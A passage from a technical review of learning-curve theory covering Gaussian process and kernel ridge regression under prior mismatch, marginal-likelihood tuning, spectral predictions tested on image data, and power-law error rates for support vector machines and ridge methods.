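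In the last row, the eigenvalues fall as exp(−2π²l²q²) with the frequency q, so the student learns frequencies only up to about √(log(n/σ²)). The teacher's variance above a frequency q is proportional to 1/q, so the error falls only as 1/√(log(n/σ²)). If n/σ² is 1,000, halving the error requires raising n/σ² to about 10¹². A prior that is too smooth therefore harms generalisation far more than one that is too rough, although the radial basis function kernel, which assumes a very smooth function, is a standard choice.

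Sollich's simulations, with a once-differentiable teacher and three different students, agreed with these predictions but covered too small a range of n to determine the exponents. *Information Rates of Nonparametric Gaussian Process Methods* (van der Vaart and van Zanten, 2011) provides firmer support by proving that the error tends to zero for every continuous function. It concludes that good performance requires a prior as smooth as the function. When the radial basis function kernel has a fixed length scale, its error on a function of limited smoothness falls only as a power of 1/log n.

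None of this happens in a model with a fixed number N of parameters. Once n is much larger than σ² divided by the model's smallest nonzero eigenvalue, the data determine every parameter. The formula then gives ε ≈ Nσ∗²/n, whatever noise level and eigenvalues the student has. A Gaussian process usually has infinitely many eigenvalues with a finite sum, so some are always below σ²/n. The prior still determines the prediction for those modes, and Sollich concludes that the learning curve never becomes independent of the mismatch. In high dimension the eigenvalues of successive degrees differ by a factor of order d, so the data can determine the modes of one degree completely before they affect those of the next. This is why the approach to those plateaux does not depend on the student.

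### Tuning the prior by marginal likelihood

In practice people rarely keep a fixed prior. They usually choose the length scale, the size of the kernel and the noise variance by maximising the marginal likelihood, also called the evidence, which is the probability density that the prior assigns to the training outputs:

log p(**y**) = −½ **y**ᵀ(**K** + σ²I)⁻¹**y** − ½ log det(**K** + σ²I) − (n/2) log 2π.

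The first term penalises priors under which the observed outputs are surprisingly large, and the second penalises priors that allow a wide range of outputs. If the outputs are pure noise and **K** is negligible, the average of the expression is −(n/2)(σ∗²/σ² + log σ²) plus a constant, which is largest at σ² = σ∗².

Sollich's 2001 paper left open whether this tuning protects against mismatch, and in particular whether adjusting the length scale would prevent logarithmic learning in a radial basis function student. Sollich (2004) calculated the average evidence in *Can Gaussian Process Regression Be Made Robust Against Model Mismatch?* and found that, for high-dimensional inputs, the student that maximises it reaches the Bayes-optimal error. According to Viering and Loog, the tuning removes the over-fitting peaks on binary inputs and makes the learning curve monotone.

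However, the tuned noise level need not be the true one, because the error in stage L depends on the effective noise level. To minimise that error, the student only has to match the ratio (g∗_> + σ∗²)/g∗_L, which it can do with a large σ² or with a rough kernel that has a large g_>. The required ratio changes as n grows and new degrees become learnable.

A student with an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck kernel on binary inputs cannot match a nearly linear teacher with little noise. However long its length scale, the kernel puts at least as much variance into the degrees above 1 as into degree 1, so the student's effective noise in the linear stage is at least 1 even with σ² = 0, which is too high for such a teacher. Sollich found that maximising the evidence can even make generalisation worse when the chosen hyperparameters cannot reach its theoretical maximum.

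### How much tuning recovers

For inputs of fixed dimension, a student with a radial basis function kernel can largely match the learning rate of a matched student if its length scale l shrinks as the number of examples n grows. In one dimension, the student learns a number of modes proportional to 1/l, apart from a logarithmic factor. With l ∝ n^(−1/b∗), the noise and the unlearnt part of the teacher each contribute an error of order n^(−(b∗−1)/b∗), the same rate as for a matched student. For a teacher with b∗ = 2, the length scale should therefore be about ten times shorter when there is a hundred times more data.

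The student does not need to know b∗ in advance. *Adaptive Bayesian estimation using a Gaussian random field with inverse Gamma bandwidth* (2009) puts a prior on the length scale and proves that a single such prior reaches the optimal rate, up to a logarithmic factor, at every level of smoothness. Hadji and Szábo (2019), in *Can we trust Bayesian uncertainty quantification from Gaussian process priors*, derive similar rates when the student chooses the length scale by marginal likelihood. Their proof covers a close relative of the radial basis function prior, in an idealised form of regression where the student observes the whole function with noise.

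Tuning can only select a prior from the chosen family. Rousseau and Szabo (2015), in *Asymptotic behaviour of the empirical Bayes posteriors*, prove under general conditions that maximising the marginal likelihood gives hyperparameters whose rate is close to the best in the family. *Adaptive sparse variational approximations for Gaussian process regression* (2025) proves a version for random inputs and extends the analysis to approximations that make large data sets manageable. If the family contains priors of every smoothness, tuning gives a nearly optimal rate for every teacher. Rousseau and Szabo note that if only the overall size of the kernel can vary, tuning can compensate for a wrong smoothness, but not when the teacher is too smooth.

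As the teacher gets smoother, choosing the kernel's size by marginal likelihood stops giving the optimal rate sooner than necessary. *Adaptive Bayesian credible sets in regression with a Gaussian process prior* (2015) compares this method with choosing the size by an estimate of the prediction error. Translated into decay exponents, marginal likelihood gives the optimal rate for teachers up to b∗ = b + 1, and the error estimate does so up to b∗ = 2b + 1. For an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck student (b = 2) and a once-differentiable teacher (b∗ = 4), the learning curve's exponent is 1/2 with a fixed kernel, 2/3 with marginal likelihood and the optimal 3/4 with the error estimate. Marginal likelihood gives more weight than the squared error does to the shrinkage of modes already learnt, so it can favour too large a kernel, which lets in more noise.

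*Monotonicity and Double Descent in Uncertainty Estimation with Gaussian Processes* (2022) describes a related disagreement about whether the marginal likelihood should behave like the test error. Work by Fong and Holmes that connects marginal likelihood to cross-validation suggests that it should, but an earlier statistical physics calculation by Bruce and Saad suggests otherwise.

The plateau caused by an underestimated noise level is easier to avoid. *Optimal plug-in Gaussian processes for modeling derivatives* (2022) shows that marginal likelihood can estimate the noise at the parametric rate while the student learns the function at its optimal rate. This is possible in fixed dimension because more data eventually separates noise from fine detail in the function. In the high-dimensional stages, the two remain indistinguishable until n reaches the next power of d.

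### Error bars after tuning

A tuned prior can predict well and still give misleading error bars. Hadji and Szabó prove that for a large class of typical functions, the error bars of their tuned prior almost never contain the true function when n is large. Widening the bars by a constant factor does not help. This happens because tuning by marginal likelihood gives too long a length scale. The student then smooths away detail, and its posterior variance does not account for the loss.

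Another simulation used ordinary regression with a radial basis function kernel, with the noise variance tuned as well. Over 100 repetitions with 1,000 examples each, the 95% intervals contained the true value 97% of the time at one test input, 57% at another, and never at the function's maximum. Shortening the length scale by a factor related to log n raised these figures to 98%, 97% and 50%, but made the intervals more than twice as wide. A kernel with power-law eigenvalues captured the function better but took much longer to compute.

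No choice of length scale or noise variance helps if the noise has a different form from the one the student assumes. Viering and Loog describe a case from Grünwald and van Ommen in which about half of the training examples come from the assumed model and the rest lie at one fixed point without noise. Bayesian linear regression with a prior over its hyperparameters eventually learns the correct function, but its learning curve first has a broad peak. Grünwald and van Ommen reduce the peak by raising the likelihood to a power below 1, so that each example counts for less. They choose this power by a separate procedure because Bayes' rule cannot determine it.

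## Kernel regression tested on image data

Calculating a learning curve requires knowing the teacher and the modes of the kernel, but nobody can write down either for photographs. *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks* (Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan, 2020) measured both from a data set of handwritten digits, and the resulting curves matched the errors of actual kernel regression. *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression* (Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2020) extended the tests to label noise and colour photographs.

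### The error mode by mode

The target is now any fixed function f(x) = Σ_i f_i φ_i(x), the labels carry noise of variance σ², and the student is kernel ridge regression with ridge δ. The predicted error is

ε = [Σ_i f_i² κ²/(κ + nλ_i)² + γσ²] / (1 − γ),

κ = δ + Σ_i κλ_i/(κ + nλ_i), γ = Σ_i nλ_i²/(κ + nλ_i)².

This formula has the same form as Malzahn and Opper's result for a fixed teacher with uniform inputs, but it applies to any kernel and any input distribution. Bordelon and colleagues derived the noise-free version both from Sollich's argument about one extra example and from the replica method. For a Gaussian process with a correct prior, δ equals σ² and the sum in the second line equals ε, so the effective ridge κ is σ² + ε. Even when δ = 0, κ stays positive as long as there are more modes than examples, because the modes that the student cannot yet resolve act as a penalty on the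 rest.

Without noise, the component f_i contributes

ε_i = f_i² κ² / [(1 − γ)(κ + nλ_i)²].

The fraction of a mode's initial error that remains depends on its eigenvalue only through nλ_i/κ. More examples raise n/κ for all modes at once, so at any n this fraction is smaller for modes with larger eigenvalues. For large n it is proportional to 1/λ_i², so if one eigenvalue is ten times another, the fraction remaining in its mode is a hundred times smaller.

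Take eigenvalues that fall as i^(−2) and no ridge. The sums then give γ = ½, and the contributions are:

| Mode | Contribution to the error, relative to f_i² |
|---|---|
| n/10 | 0.001 |
| n/2 | 0.29 |
| n | 1.0 |
| 10n | 2.0 |

The last value looks impossible, because the student leaves mode 10n close to zero and so can miss at most f_i² there. The excess is the error that this unlearnt component causes in the estimates of other modes, which the formula counts under mode 10n. Bordelon and colleagues acknowledge that in a full treatment the error in one mode might also depend on the other coefficients. Their simulations agreed with the predicted errors of individual degrees, but the targets had coefficients with variance proportional to λ_i². For such targets, the result is the same whether the error is counted under the mode that causes it or the mode where it occurs.

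### How well a kernel suits a task

Canatar and colleagues measure the match between kernel and target by the cumulative power distribution,

C(k) = Σ_(i≤k) f_i² / Σ_i f_i²,

which is the share of the target's variance in the k leading modes. They call this match task–model alignment. If one target has a higher C(k) than another at every k, for the same kernel and inputs, then without noise it has a lower relative error at every n. The proof is short. The relative error is an average of the mode errors weighted by each mode's share of the power, and the mode errors increase down the spectrum, so moving power towards the leading modes can only lower the average.

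In the example above, a target with 95% of its power in the first n/10 modes has an error of at most 10% of its variance. A target with half of its power beyond mode 10n has an error of about 100% or more, so predicting zero would do about as well or better. Comparing targets this way works only for a fixed kernel. Comparing two kernels on one target requires their eigenvalues as well as C(k).

### Measuring the spectrum

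The recipe for real data is to treat the data set as if it were the whole distribution. Each of its M images, training and test images together, gets probability 1/M. The eigenvalue problem then reduces to diagonalising the M × M matrix of kernel values. Its eigenvalues divided by M are the λ_i, and its eigenvectors, scaled to a mean square of 1, are the values of the modes on the images. The target's coefficients follow by projecting the labels y_μ onto the modes:

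f_i = (1/M) Σ_μ y_μ φ_i(x_μ).

With several classes, each label becomes a vector with a 1 for the correct class and zeros elsewhere. Each component is a separate regression problem with the same kernel, and the total error is the sum over components. A computer then solves the equation for κ at each n. In the experiment, the student trains on n of the M images, and the error is averaged over all M. Nothing in the calculation is adjusted to fit the measured curve.

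### Digits and photographs

Bordelon and colleagues tested the theory on 8,000 images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, using the infinite-width kernel of a three-layer network. They report perfect agreement between the theory, kernel regression and a trained neural network. The errors fell in the predicted order, starting with the leading modes.

Canatar and colleagues asked why some digits are harder to tell apart than others. With the kernel of a two-layer network, the error fell faster for separating 0s from 1s than for separating 8s from 9s. The theory reproduced both error curves, each averaged over 50 trials. The two pairs had very similar eigenvalues but differed in C(k), which rose faster for 0s and 1s.

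The same pattern held for MNIST and the photographs of CIFAR-10, which differ more from each other. The kernel was a radial basis function with a length scale of 0.1√d, where d is the number of pixel values, and the ridge was 0.01. The spectra were similar but the cumulative powers were very different, and the theory matched the measured curves. So in these cases the eigenvalues alone would not have been enough to predict which task was easier.

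Adding label noise of variance 0.5 gave both learning curves a peak, as the theory predicted. Canatar and colleagues separated the error into the squared error of the average prediction (the bias) and the scatter of predictions between training sets (the variance). With more training data, the average prediction recovers a larger share of each coefficient, so the bias falls steadily and the variance alone produces the peak. In the solvable case of equal eigenvalues and a target of variance 1, noise above 2δ + 1 makes the error rise from the first example.

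These curves are averages over training sets. Canatar and colleagues found a good match even with only several examples, but at that size the results from individual training sets vary widely around the mean.

### Trained networks

Most of the network tests used synthetic inputs on a sphere, where the modes are known exactly and can be grouped by degree, as they can for binary inputs. Bordelon and colleagues trained two-layer networks with 10,000 hidden units on targets of a single degree, with d = 30. The networks needed fewer examples to learn lower degrees, as predicted. Four-layer networks with 500 units per layer also followed the theory. They began to learn degree 2 only after about 200 examples and did not learn degree 4 in the range tested.

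Canatar and colleagues trained a network with 50,000 hidden units on a noisy linear target with d = 25. The network followed the kernel's curve up to a certain number of examples and then deviated, while kernel regression stayed on the theoretical curve. They attribute the deviation to the network's finite width.

### Using the answers to predict the answers

The curves for MNIST and CIFAR-10 use coefficients f_i computed from the labels of every image, including the test images, so they are not forecasts. Anyone who has those labels can train the machine and measure its error directly. The experiments do check the calculation of average error from the spectrum, which is the step the theory approximates. The method also takes a lot of computation, because the kernel matrix for 60,000 images has 3.6 billion entries.

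Misiakiewicz and Saeed (2024), in *A non-asymptotic theory of Kernel Ridge Regression*, estimated the kernel spectrum from a sample of 25,000 MNIST images. They compared the resulting predictions with ridgeless regression on up to 20,000 images, using three kernels and 50 training sets for each, and the agreement was very good. The predictions still required more labelled images than the regression was trained on.

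It is better to calculate the modes than to measure them. *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics* proposes a formula for the modes and their eigenvalues, for kernels that do not change when all inputs are rotated together. Let z_j be the principal components of the images, each scaled to variance 1, and γ_j their original variances. The proposed modes are products of Hermite polynomials in the z_j, which are orthogonal under a Gaussian distribution (1, z, (z² − 1)/√2 and so on). The eigenvalue of a mode of degree ℓ is a constant c_ℓ, which depends on the kernel, times the product of the γ_j, each raised to the mode's degree in z_j.

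The reasoning is easiest to follow for a wide Gaussian kernel in one dimension. Its features are nearly 1, x, x² and so on, each with a much smaller variance than the one before. The largest mode is therefore the constant, the second is x, and the third is what remains of x² after removing its overlap with the constant. For Gaussian inputs, this third mode is the second Hermite polynomial. The paper proves the formula for Gaussian inputs in the limit of wide kernels.

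Although real images are not Gaussian, the formula was accurate enough to predict learning curves on ImageNet, on house numbers (SVHN) and on an enlarged version of CIFAR, without any kernel matrix. The target's coefficients still have to come from labelled images, but the same ones work for every kernel. The formula was less accurate for narrow kernels, and for simple data such as MNIST and tables of numbers, whose components are less Gaussian. Since predictions from the measured spectrum worked well on MNIST, non-Gaussian data seems to reduce the accuracy of the formula for the spectrum more than that of the step from spectrum to error.

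Under this formula, the order of learning also depends on the variances of the components. On binary inputs all components have the same variance, so the student learns the linear part before any of the quadratic part. In images the variances differ greatly, so the student can learn some quadratic terms before some linear ones. Suppose c_1 = c_2 = 1, the two leading components have variance 0.1, and a weak component has variance 0.005. The product of the leading two has eigenvalue 0.01, twice that of the weak component, so the student learns the product first.

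In *Learning between the peaks*, Rizzi, Wortsman Zurich and Loureiro (2026) worked out the learning curve for polynomial kernels when the inputs are Gaussian and the variance of component j falls as j^(−a). They build on eigenvalue bounds from *Kernel ridge regression under power-law data* (2025). For a between 0 and 1, the degree-m part of a target concentrated on the leading components becomes learnable with on the order of d^(m(1−a)) examples, where d is the input dimension. If the variances were equal, it would require on the order of d^m. With a = ½ and d = 3,072, the size of a CIFAR image, the quadratic part takes on the order of 3,000 examples instead of 9 million.

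As a grows, the peaks caused by noise get flatter but stay at whole powers of d, so the drops in the learning curve no longer coincide with them. For a > 1 the effective dimension is finite and the peaks disappear. Without a ridge, the noise then adds the same error however many examples there are.

### Treating features as Gaussian

The derivation treats the modes, evaluated on random inputs, as Gaussian variables, an assumption that Canatar and colleagues list among the limitations of their theory. The modes are in fact dependent, as the example of x₁, x₂ and x₁x₂ showed.

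Sollich's approximation is good when the student's uncertainty at a new input, ψᵀ**G**ψ, is about the same for all inputs, whether or not the modes are Gaussian.

Misiakiewicz and Saeed proved that, under certain conditions, the true error is close to the formula with high probability for a single training set and a fixed target. They replace functions of a large random matrix with fixed values, known as deterministic equivalents, and bound the difference. They split the modes into a leading group and the rest. In the leading group, expressions such as ψᵀ**G**ψ must stay close to their averages, and weighted sums of the features must rarely take extreme values. The remaining modes must contribute little more to the kernel matrix than a constant on its diagonal, as the high degrees do for support vector machines with noisy labels.

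For kernels that depend on x·x′ and inputs spread evenly over a sphere, the relative difference is at most of order

√(d^(ℓ−1)/n) + √(n/d^(ℓ+1)),

up to logarithms, where ℓ is the whole number closest to log n/log d. The worst case lies halfway between two powers of d, where the bound is d^(−1/4). At d = 24 that is 0.45, even before any constant. Yet in simulations at d = 24, with noise of variance 0.1, no ridge and up to 20,000 examples, the formula followed learning curves with several peaks closely. The guarantee is much weaker than the observed agreement.

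The same conditions make generalised cross-validation reliable. Misiakiewicz and Saeed prove that this estimator, which also follows from Malzahn and Opper's relation, is close to the test error for a range of ridges at once, including zero. A practitioner can therefore choose a nearly optimal ridge from the training data, without needing the spectrum or test labels.

The proof's scope is less clear. *Large Dimensional Kernel Ridge Regression* (2026) argues that the proof's conditions are hard to verify for many common kernels, and that even on the sphere they have been confirmed only in a special case. *A general technique for approximating high-dimensional empirical kernel matrices* notes that all results of this type require the kernel's eigenvalues and eigenfunctions, which are rarely known outside spheres and binary cubes. Rizzi and colleagues recently added another case by solving polynomial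 kernels on Gaussian inputs with unequal variances. Misiakiewicz and Saeed also point out that it is easy to construct kernels whose test error never settles to a typical value.

*A Comprehensive Analysis on the Learning Curve in Kernel Ridge Regression* counts a ridge δ as strong if it is at least of the order of n times the nth eigenvalue. Below that level, Gaussian features with power-law eigenvalues always give a constant error from noise, but real kernels need not. In experiments on a disk, the error from noise stayed bounded for the kernel exp(−|x − x′|/l) but grew with n for the infinite-width kernel of a network with one hidden layer.

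### Failure at a class boundary

The formula needs an even larger ridge if the data thin out between two classes. In *Failure and success of the spectral bias prediction for Kernel Ridge Regression*, Tomasini, Sclocchi and Wyart (2022) studied the target sign(x₁) with inputs whose density vanishes as |x₁|^χ at the boundary. They used the kernel exp(−|x − x′|/l) and noise-free labels.

In one dimension and without a ridge, the prediction is close to the correct label everywhere except between the last example on the left of the boundary and the first on the right, where it is roughly a straight line from −1 to 1. The error therefore scales as the probability that a test input falls into this gap, which is of order 1/n for every χ. The spectral formula instead gives n^(−2(1+χ)/(2+χ)), or n^(−4/3) for χ = 1, which falls too fast. The formula fails because the replica calculation assumes that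 the error averages out as n grows, and it does not when it depends on the positions of just two examples.

For higher dimensions, Tomasini and colleagues compare the distance between neighbouring examples at the boundary with the width over which the prediction changes sign. The resulting exponents, with which the error falls as n grows, are (1 + χ)/(d + χ) for the true error and (1 + 1/d)(1 + χ)/(1 + d + χ) for the formula. For χ = 1 they are:

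| Dimension | True exponent | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.182 | 0.183 |

A ridge widens the region in which the prediction changes sign. Once this region contains many examples, the error averages out and the formula is right. Simulations in one and two dimensions confirmed that the crossover occurs at a ridge of order n^(−1/(d+χ)). In one dimension, the kernel alignment risk estimator of Jacot and colleagues, which estimates the error from the training data, also failed below this ridge.

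CIFAR-10, with its ten classes grouped into two, behaved like this model with d = 35 and χ = 1.5. At small ridges, predictions from different training sets differed near the boundary, and increasing n a hundredfold only halved the difference. Ridgeless regression on these images is in the regime where the theory's assumption fails. But at d = 35 the two exponents agree to within about 0.1%, so the failure barely affects the learning curve, and the theory's success on images is weaker evidence for the assumption than it seems.

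### When the loss is not the squared error

Squared error is an easy test for a Gaussian model, because it depends only on the means and covariances of the outputs, which the model matches by construction. Wen, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied other losses in *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it*. Their student was linear in random nonlinear features, with the numbers of features and examples both of order d², where d is the input dimension. One target was a polynomial with random coefficients on all products of the input components, and the other depended on a single direction in input space. The Gaussian model gives identical predictions for both targets.

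In simulations at d = 50 with 1,250 examples, these predictions were right for the random polynomial whether training and testing used squared error or a classification loss. For the single-direction target, they were right only if both used squared error. If that target is (u² − 1)/√2, where u is the input's component along the direction, a student that learns it has an output of the same shape, which is positive for 32% of inputs. A Gaussian output with the same mean and variance is positive for 50%. This difference affects the misclassification rate but not the squared error. *Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization* (2026) likewise finds that with squared loss the Gaussian model can predict the error correctly even when the outputs on new inputs are not Gaussian.

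Wen and colleagues correct the theory by keeping the one non-Gaussian component along the target's direction and treating everything else as Gaussian. They prove that this gives the correct errors for a large class of losses. Dietrich and colleagues did not need this correction for their support vector machines, because their teachers had random weights on every product of components. A quadratic rule that depends on only a few directions would probably require it.

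## Support vector machines against squared-error fitting when eigenvalues follow a power law

The spectral formula for kernel regression depends on every eigenvalue of the kernel and every coefficient of the target. If both fall as power laws, two exponents are enough to describe them, and the learning curve becomes a power of n. One can then compare learning methods over a whole class of tasks. For classification without label noise, the maximum-margin machine learns faster than squared-error fitting with the best ridge penalty. For regression with noise, ridge regression does better than the support vector method.

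### Two exponents for a task

As before, the eigenvalues fall as λ_i = i^(−b), with b > 1. The target f(x) = Σ_i f_i φ_i(x) has squared coefficients

f_i² = i^(−1−2br),

so its variance beyond mode k is of order k^(−2br). A large source exponent r means that most of the target lies in the leading modes. Statisticians state these assumptions as a capacity condition, that Σ_i λ_i^(1/b) is finite, and a source condition, that Σ_i f_i² λ_i^(−2r) is finite. The power laws lie on the border of both.

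The value r = ½ separates smooth targets from rough ones. To represent a target exactly, the student needs a weight vector of squared length Σ_i f_i²/λ_i, which is finite only for r > ½. The student can still approximate rougher targets arbitrarily closely, but the weight vector grows without limit as the approximation improves. A random teacher with decay exponent b∗ has r = (b∗ − 1)/(2b), so r is below ½ when the prior is correct (b∗ = b).

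### Rates for regression

In *Asymptotic learning curves of kernel methods*, Spigler, Geiger and Wyart (2019) measured the exponents on images. They separated odd from even digits in MNIST, and two groups of five classes in CIFAR-10. The error fell as about n^(−0.4) on MNIST and n^(−0.1) on CIFAR-10. Gaussian and Laplace kernels gave nearly the same exponents, and so did ridgeless regression and soft-margin classification. Spigler and colleagues could not explain this agreement.

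They did explain the size of the regression exponents. For a random teacher, noise-free outputs and training inputs on a regular lattice, they proved that the error falls with exponent

min(b∗ − 1, 2b).

Without noise, the student learns roughly n modes, and the first value comes from the teacher's variance in the remaining modes. The second value applies to very smooth teachers, where the student's small errors in the leading modes dominate. As n grew, simulations with random inputs on a sphere approached the same exponents.

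For images, Spigler and colleagues added up the squared coefficients beyond mode n. The sum fell with exponent 0.36 for MNIST and 0.07 for CIFAR-10, close to the measured rates. In the lattice theory, an exponent of 0.4 in 784 dimensions would require a target with more than 150 derivatives. But the distance between neighbouring MNIST images shrinks with n as it would in about 15 dimensions, so three derivatives are enough.

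Cui, Loureiro and colleagues (2021), in *Generalization Error Rates in Kernel Regression*, added noise and a ridge. Their results follow from counting the modes that the student has learnt. If there are k of them, the error against the noise-free target is, up to constants,

ε ≈ k^(−2bt) + σ²k/n, with t = min(r, 1).

The first term is the part of the target that the student misses. It stops improving at r = 1 because a ridge also shrinks the leading modes slightly, and for smoother targets this shrinkage is the larger error. The second term is the noise in the k fitted coefficients, where k is about n without a ridge, and a ridge δ reduces it to the number of eigenvalues above δ/n.

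With no ridge, the error therefore falls as n^(−2bt) until it levels off at the order of σ². A student that assumes too little noise reaches this same plateau. The best ridge balances the two terms, and at large n the error then falls as n^(−2bt/(1 + 2bt)). At small n the noise hardly matters, so the error with the best ridge also falls at the noise-free rate, n^(−2bt).

For b = 2 and r = ½, the exponent drops from 2 to ⅔ as n grows. Lowering the error tenfold takes about three times as many examples at the fast rate and about 32 times as many at the slow rate. If the noise has standard deviation 0.01, Cui and colleagues predict the fast rate for n well below 100 and the slow rate for n well above 10,000. With little noise, an experiment may never have enough examples to reach the slow rate.

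This crossover settled a disagreement in the literature. Statisticians had long known that the slow rate is the best that can be guaranteed for the worst target with given b and r. Cui and colleagues showed that Spigler and colleagues had found faster rates because of a difference in noise, rather than the difference between typical and worst cases that Spigler and colleagues had proposed. With the same noise and a tuned ridge, the typical error falls at the worst-case rate.

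They also tested the rates on real data with Gaussian noise added to the labels, estimating b and r from the kernel matrix and the labels rather than from the learning curves. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, the learning curve for ridgeless regression showed both the initial decay and the plateau. The two rates for a tuned ridge were harder to distinguish because their exponents are close. For MNIST with a polynomial kernel, b = 1.2 and r = 0.15, which gives exponents of 0.36 and 0.26. For a data set of superconducting materials, the exponents are 0.25 and 0.20.

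### Rates for classification

Cui, Loureiro and colleagues (2022), in *Error Rates for Kernel Classification under Source and Capacity Conditions*, used the same model for classifiers. The label is now sign(f(x)), without noise, and the error is the probability of misclassification. With s = min(r, ½) and t = min(r, 1), they find

maximum margin: ε ∝ n^(−bs/(1+bs)),

best ridge: ε ∝ n^(−bt/(1+2bt)).

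The ridge classifier fits the labels ±1 by squared error and takes the sign of the result. The maximum-margin exponent is larger for every b > 1 and r > 0. For b = 2 the values are:

| Source exponent r | Maximum margin | Best ridge | Increase in n for a tenfold lower error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ¼ | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1,000 against 10,000 times |
| ½ | 1/2 | 1/3 | 100 against 1,000 times |
| 1 or more | 1/2 | 2/5 | 100 against 316 times |

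Counting modes explains the difference. The error is proportional to the angle between student and teacher. The unlearnt modes contribute about k^(−br) to this angle with either method, apart from the limits on smooth targets, but the error in the k learnt modes depends on the method.

In squared-error fitting, the nonlinear part of the labels acts as noise, as it does for a linear student. The learnt modes contribute √(k/n) to the angle, and setting this equal to k^(−bt) gives the ridge exponent. If the ridge is too weak, k is about n and the classifier's error levels off far from zero, even though every label is correct.

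The maximum-margin machine has no such noise, because it lets outputs exceed 1. Its learnt modes contribute only k/n to the error, which is the perceptron's 1/α law with k in place of d. Setting k/n equal to k^(−br) gives the exponent br/(1 + br), the stated result for r up to ½.

For smoother targets the machine fits more modes than it should. The soft-margin picture used for noisy rules suggests why. The modes beyond k mainly correct individual examples, and their eigenvalues add up to g ≈ k^(1−b). Let S be the typical size of the output. Only a fraction of about 1/S of the examples lies close enough to the boundary to need correcting, which adds about n/(Sg) to |w|². The learnt part of the target adds S²N, where N = Σ_(i≤k) f_i²/λ_i. Minimising the sum gives

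S³ ≈ n/(gN).

The roughly n/S support vectors can determine about as many modes, so k ≈ n/S. For r < ½, N grows as k^(b−2br), and the two relations give k ≈ n^(1/(1+br)), which is exactly the balance above. For r > ½, N stays finite and k ≈ n^(1/(1+b/2)), which does not depend on r. The fitting error k/n then dominates, so a smoother target no longer helps.

The fraction of support vectors, k/n, falls at the same rate as the error, so Vapnik's leave-one-out bound has the right exponent here, as it does for the perceptron.

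A soft margin does not improve the exponent. For r up to ½, Cui and colleagues find that a penalty on violations either leaves the rate unchanged or slows it, and their simulations suggest the same for smoother targets. This agrees with Risau-Gusman and Gordon's result for linear rules, where tuning the soft margin changed the constant but not the 1/α law.

### Proofs, conjectures and worst-case bounds

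The equations behind these rates come from *Learning curves of generic features maps for realistic datasets* (Loureiro, Gerbelot and colleagues, 2021), which proves them for Gaussian features when the number of features grows in proportion to n. In that setting, the probability that the error differs from its predicted value by more than a fixed amount falls exponentially with n. Cui and colleagues apply the equations to infinitely many features, where the ratio of examples to features is zero, and conjecture that they remain valid. The same step worked for ridge regression, where Jin, Banerjee and Montúfar later proved the rates under weaker conditions on the features.

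The derivation of the maximum-margin exponent also relies on a guess. Cui and colleagues reduced the equations to one unknown, the exponent of k. They found its value by assuming that the leading corrections to two order parameters decay at the same rate, and confirmed the result by solving the equations numerically. The soft-margin argument above makes the guess more credible but is not a proof either.

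For comparison, they worked out a worst-case bound from the 2008 textbook *Support Vector Machines* by Steinwart and Christmann. It requires an estimate of how well weights of limited length can fit the labels. For a student of length c that points along the teacher, only inputs near the boundary violate the margin, and their average penalty is about 1/c. Adding a length penalty λc² and minimising over c gives a total of order λ^(1/3). With this estimate, the theorem guarantees an error that falls with exponent

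min(½, b/(3 + b)) for r > ½.

The predicted exponent is b/(2 + b). For b = 2, the prediction is ½ and the guaranteed exponent is 2/5. For very large b, the prediction approaches 1 and the guarantee approaches ½. In the simulations, the learning curves clearly fell faster than the bound. Typical and worst-case rates thus agree for noisy regression but, judging by this bound, differ for noiseless classification. Steinwart and Scovel's earlier rates for Gaussian kernels depend on conditions in the input space, which Cui and colleagues did not translate into b and r.

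### Simulations and images

The synthetic tests used 10,000 Gaussian features and averaged over 40 training sets. For both maximum-margin and ridge classifiers, the measured errors followed the numerical solution of the equations and the predicted power laws.

Real images have no known target function behind their labels, so Cui and colleagues trained a maximum-margin classifier on the whole data set and treated it as the teacher. The tasks were animals against vehicles in CIFAR-10, T-shirts against coats in Fashion-MNIST, and 8s against 1s in MNIST. Other classifiers that label every image correctly gave similar values of r.

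| Data and kernel | b | r | Predicted, maximum margin | Predicted, best ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, polynomial | 1.51 | 0.07 | 0.095 | 0.086 |
| CIFAR-10, Gaussian | 1.005 | 0.07 | 0.067 | 0.063 |
| Fashion-MNIST, Gaussian | 1.72 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| MNIST, Gaussian | 1.65 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.28 |

The learning curves agreed well with these exponents overall, but only the last two rows really test the ranking. For CIFAR-10 with the polynomial kernel, the two rates predict nearly the same improvement, with a hundred times more data lowering the error by 35% at one rate and 33% at the other. The estimated exponents are also uncertain, because measured spectra follow a power law only over part of their range. For the Gaussian kernel on CIFAR-10, Cui and colleagues also report b = 1.16 and r = 0.10, which would raise the maximum-margin exponent from 0.07 to 0.10.

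Some curves followed different rates. With a polynomial kernel, Fashion-MNIST matched the rates for noisy labels even without added noise. With a Gaussian kernel, MNIST changed from the noise-free to the noisy rates as n grew. The theory describes both kinds of curve, but b and r alone do not determine which one a data set follows.

### Support vector regression

Support vector regression carries the idea of a margin over to numerical outputs. The student minimises ½|w|² while keeping every training error within a tolerance τ:

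|y_μ − f(x_μ)| ≤ τ for μ = 1, …, n.

Support vector regression only requires predictions to stay inside a tube around the training outputs. Canatar and Chung (2025), in *Statistical Mechanics of Support Vector Regression*, calculated its learning curve with the replica method and recovered the same equations from the general result of Loureiro and colleagues. They penalised squared violations of the tube, whereas the standard method penalises violations linearly, but this difference disappears when every training prediction must stay inside the tube.

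Here the load α is the number of examples per feature. An example affects the solution only if the student would otherwise miss it by more than τ. The errors on unseen examples are Gaussian with variance ε, so the effective load is

α̃ = α P(|z| > τ/√ε),

where z is a standard Gaussian variable. The student can fit all its examples as long as α̃ is below 1. For τ = 0 this is the familiar threshold of one example per feature. A wider tube moves the threshold to larger loads.

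Canatar and Chung illustrate this with outputs of variance 1 and features that contain irrelevant variation. In one of their examples, this variation leaves an error of ⅓ even with unlimited data. Their equations then give:

| Tolerance τ | Largest load the student can fit | Error at that load |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | diverges |
| 0.51 | 1.6 | 1.04 |
| 0.80 | 3.2 | 0.63 |

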